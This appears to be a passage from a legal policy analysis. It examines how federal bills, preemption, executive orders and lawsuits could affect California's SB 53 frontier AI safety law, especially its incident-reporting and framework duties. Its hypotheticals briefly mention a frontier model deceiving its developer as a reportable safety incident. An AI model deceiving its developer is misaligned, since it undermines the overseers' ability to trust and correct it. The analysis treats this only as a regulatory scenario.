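The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court ruled. In August, the department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

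In March 2026, the White House published nonbinding recommendations to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement in which it argues that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

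#### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It combined federal rules for frontier developers with preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The preemption would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

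Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three laws. The draft never had legal force because its sponsors released it for comment and did not formally introduce it.

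#### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft's preemption, this ban has no expiry date.

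The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They may introduce a different version. On 19 November, Trahan called for *floor preemption*, which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law and override weaker ones. Democrats will control the House from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

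OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the rules that states have already adopted into federal law and then preempt the states. The proposal has no legal force, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act follows much the same plan.

### Four possible outcomes

The table shows what would happen to the main parts of SB 53 in four cases.

| Federal action | Incident reporting | Assessment and publication duties | Definition review |
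|---|---|---|---|
| A federal reporting duty without preemption | Both duties apply unless Cal OES designates the federal rule and the developer opts in. | No change | Continues, with a federal definition to consider |
| Preemption with equivalent federal duties | The federal duty replaces California's. | Federal duties replace most of California's. | Continues, but the definitions decide very little |
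| Preemption with no federal duties | No one has to report. | Publication becomes voluntary. | Continues, with no enforceable duties to update |
| An executive order or lawsuit alone | No change unless a court blocks the duty | No change unless a court blocks them | No change |

#### A federal reporting duty without preemption

Suppose Congress enacts only the FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rules, and they take effect on 1 July 2027. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

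The federal rule would also cover more incidents than California's. If a developer learned on 1 September that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights, it would have to tell the Commerce Department by 4 September, even if nobody was hurt. It would not have to tell Cal OES, because California's rule covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the incident was a deception that both laws covered, the developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department by 4 September and to Cal OES by 16 September.

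A developer can obey both laws, so the federal rule would probably not preempt California's by implication. A developer might argue that Congress wanted all reports to go through one confidential channel, but Congress could settle the question with a savings clause.

These rules would probably be the first federal instrument to pass both of SB 53's designation tests, since they cover all four kinds of incident, have shorter deadlines and address catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department could later undermine the designation, because the bill would let it raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation. If it raised the threshold to 10^27, the federal rule would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Cal OES would probably have to revoke the designation.

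The duties in section 22757.12 would not change. If Congress also enacted the bill's definitions, the Department of Technology's duty to align with federal definitions would apply. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This definition would cover some heavily funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses, though not those without revenue.

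#### Preemption with equivalent federal duties

The FRONTIER Act as introduced is the clearest example of this case. It would end California's incident-reporting duty, and a designation could not restore that duty, because the state would have no reporting duty for a federal rule to replace.

California could still receive incident reports under the bill, which would let state attorneys general opt in to receive copies and sue developers under federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The state would get more information than under SB 53's designation clause, under which California may never see a federal report. But the reports would go to the Attorney General rather than to Cal OES.

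The federal assessment duties would be stricter than California's in several ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, whereas SB 53 leaves the thresholds and tests to each developer. Large developers would need annual audits. The largest would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their risk controls were adequate.

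Some duties would become narrower. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the federal ban would cover only statements knowingly made in transparency reports. California's general laws on false advertising would survive under a savings clause. The state's whistleblower protections probably would too, because the federal bill's three areas concern what developers disclose and who audits them, not how they treat employees.

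The bill's timing could leave a gap because its preemption section has no delayed start, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a reporting system and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks.

| Date | If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | California can no longer enforce its reporting and framework duties. |
| 28 December 2027 | The Commerce Department's deadline for setting up the reporting system arrives. |
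| 1 July 2028 | Existing large developers must have published federal frameworks. |

If a model deceived its developer in September 2027, the developer might have no state duty to report the deception and no federal system through which to report it. The developer would still have to alert law enforcement if lives were at imminent risk. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

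The word "new" in the preemption section is also ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they predate the federal law, or that a state duty identical to a federal one adds nothing new. The sponsors clearly intended otherwise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 among the laws the section targets, and the ban on enforcing state laws would do little if it spared every existing one. But a court would start with the text, so the drafters would be wise to remove or define the word.

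The preemption could also reach further than the federal duties, because the bill would bar states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any "AI model" but would itself require reports only for frontier models. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations caused a disaster, neither the states nor the federal government could require a report under these rules. The Commerce Department could not extend the duty to such models by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows it only to raise it. This gap would be serious, given Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

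California's Department of Technology would still have to review the definitions each year, because its duty to advise the Legislature places no obligation on developers. But if the department recommended covering smaller models, the Legislature probably could not require their developers to report incidents.

The review would be more useful if the preemption expired after three years, as in the June draft. SB 53 would remain law and become enforceable again when the preemption ended. By then, more efficient training methods could have made the compute threshold far too high, but the Department's reports could help legislators update it before enforcement resumed.

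Trahan's floor would probably preempt California's present reporting rule because that rule is slower than the federal one and requires actual harm in most cases. A stricter California law could survive, including one based on the state's November proposals. The result for SB 53 would depend on whether courts compared whole laws or individual duties, because its reporting rule is weaker than the federal one but its ban on false statements is broader.

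A federal floor would also mean that a designation could matter only if the federal and California reporting rules were nearly equal in strictness. A stricter federal rule would displace California's without a designation, and a much weaker one would fail the equivalence test.

#### Preemption with no federal duties

The ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws and would not have created federal safety duties to replace them. If Congress passed a similar ban now, developers would not have to report incidents under SB 53, and the Attorney General could not sue a company for breaking its own framework.

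If federal law preempted SB 53, Cal OES could keep its portal open for voluntary reports. Developers could also keep publishing frameworks, as the major developers did before SB 53. But they could weaken or delete those frameworks without the notice and justification that SB 53 requires, unless another law applied.

Cal OES could not use the designation clause to avoid preemption. Any voluntary federal guidance it designated would bind developers only through SB 53, which the state could no longer enforce. The Department of Technology could still recommend better definitions, but no enforceable duties would depend on them.

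California might challenge such a ban under *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures. California could argue that a ban with no federal rules for developers is such an order.

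The argument would probably fail if the ban were well drafted. In *Murphy*, the Court treated a federal ban on state airline regulation as valid because it gave airlines a right to operate free of most state rules. Congress could give AI developers a similar right.

#### An executive order or lawsuit alone

An executive order directs federal officials, but it can displace a state law only if the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not by itself make Texas courts follow an international court's judgment. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote about the December 2025 order that the President has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

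The agencies named in the order could have more effect if Congress had given them the necessary power. A valid FCC regulation could preempt state law, which would make this case one of the previous two. But the FCC mainly regulates communications, and its authority over how companies develop AI models is doubtful. If a court upheld an FCC reporting standard but rejected its preemptive effect, Cal OES could consider designating the standard.

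The FTC's proposed policy statement is an even weaker basis for preemption because policy statements do not bind courts. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory also fits SB 53 poorly, because SB 53 does not require developers' models to give particular answers.

SB 53 would stay in force during a lawsuit unless a court blocked it or the state gave in. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, the Justice Department would have little basis for a preemption claim and would need other constitutional arguments. It could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

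A free-speech claim would be more dangerous. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and similar content. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk also compels speech. California would reply that the framework describes a company's own safety practices, and that courts give states more room to require companies to disclose facts about their products.

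Such a claim would threaten the duties to publish frameworks and risk summaries more than incident reporting, which involves short, confidential reports to the government. If the claim succeeded, SB 53 would lose the publication duties, but severability could keep incident reporting in force. Of these duties, incident reporting is the only one that a federal rule can replace under the designation clause.

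Colorado's experience shows that a lawsuit can also prompt legislators to rewrite a law. EPIC said the state's rewritten AI Act removed many important safety and testing requirements. California's Legislature could decide to weaken SB 53 rather than defend it, although its current proposals would make the state's rules stricter.

### Whether California can punish a missed federal deadline

Under SB 53, a developer that opts in to a designated federal rule and then breaks it violates state law. Federal law might preempt that provision even if it did not preempt the rest of the act.

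The main precedent against California is *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients who said bone screws in their spines had injured them sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get federal clearance. They alleged that the consultant had deceived the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about how surgeons would use the screws. The US Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claims. It called the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates "inherently federal" and reasoned that state lawsuits would interfere with the FDA's decisions about how to punish fraud. It also worried that companies would protect themselves from them by sending the FDA more information than the agency wanted.

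The same concerns could arise under SB 53. Suppose a developer reports an incident to a federal agency three days late, and the agency decides that a warning is enough. If California then seeks $1 million for the same delay, it is second-guessing the agency. Other developers might respond by reporting every minor failure to the agency.

Other decisions allow states to enforce duties that match federal ones:

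- In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a defective pacemaker. The US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on different or additional state requirements did not stop states from providing damages for breaches of matching duties.
- In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), which concerned a herbicide that damaged peanut crops, the Court similarly allowed state labeling requirements that were equivalent to federal ones.
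- In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California let a patient sue under Arizona law over a manufacturer's failure to report problems with a medical device to the FDA.

*Stengel* is especially helpful to California because it concerned a report owed to a federal agency. But the court relied on a general duty under Arizona law to warn of known dangers. SB 53 instead makes it a violation to breach the federal standard itself, which is closer to *Buckman*.

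An older California case, *California v. Zook* (1949), is closer on this point. The state had made it a crime to arrange road transport with a carrier that lacked a required federal permit. The US Supreme Court upheld the law five to four, although federal law already punished much the same conduct. California could also point out that SB 53 has its own reporting duty and that developers choose whether to use the federal alternative.

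The arguments against preemption would be weaker if Congress created a comprehensive system for regulating frontier AI. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry federal immigration papers because Congress had left no room for state rules on registering immigrants. The arguments would be stronger if the designated document were voluntary guidance, because there would be no federal penalties for California to interfere with.

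If *Buckman* barred a state penalty for missing a federal deadline, the Attorney General might still be able to enforce California's own reporting duty. In the earlier example, a developer had ten days to report under a designated federal rule, discovered an incident on 1 November and told the federal agency on 14 November. Because the developer had not met the federal standard, it was not deemed to comply with section 22757.13 for that incident and had to report to Cal OES by 16 November.

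If the developer never sent Cal OES a report, California could penalize it for breaking a state duty. But if it had sent one on 14 November, it would have met the state deadline and owed no penalty. A successful *Buckman* defense would thus stop California from enforcing the shorter federal deadline, but the state could still require a report within 15 days.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this uncertainty by letting participating state attorneys general sue under federal law. The US Attorney General could intervene in their cases, and a state case would pause if the federal government sued over the same violations. These provisions would protect federal control over enforcement, the main concern in *Buckman*. They would also make it harder for a state to claim a separate power to punish the same breach under its own law.

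### The dispute over conflicting state rules

Technology companies want one national set of rules instead of many state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, is leading the campaign for this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of SB 53 can reply that its two clauses already let California stay aligned with federal reporting rules and definitions without Congress taking away the state's power.

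One clear advantage of this arrangement over preemption is that if a federal agency weakened a designated rule too far, Cal OES could revoke the designation and California's own rule would apply again. Under ordinary preemption, the state would have to wait for Congress to act.

The clauses do not provide what companies are asking for. The designation clause covers only incident reporting, which takes much less work than publishing a framework and assessing each new model. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, but neither counts as compliance under SB 53.

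Developers also cannot rely on getting a designation, because Cal OES never has to make one. The Legislature could fix this by letting developers request a designation and requiring Cal OES to rule within a set period, such as 90 days.

California also cannot bind other states. Even if New York and Illinois accepted the same federal rule, a fourth state could pass a different law the next year, and only Congress can prevent that.

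The three state frontier laws do not strictly conflict, because a developer can comply with all of them. A developer that reports to each state within 72 hours meets every ordinary deadline. The extra work of sending three short reports is a weak reason to preempt all three laws.

The industry's argument is stronger when states regulate how companies develop AI. If California capped the share of computing power used for self-improvement at 10% and New York capped it at 5%, a developer could obey both by staying under 5%. But New York would then in effect set the limit for research done in California, and an equivalence clause for incident reports would not change that.

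Among opponents of preemption, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act nearly meets that test for the frontier models SB 53 now covers, because its reporting and audit rules are stricter. It fails that test for models below 10^26 operations, because states could not require incident reports on them and the Commerce Department could not lower the threshold.
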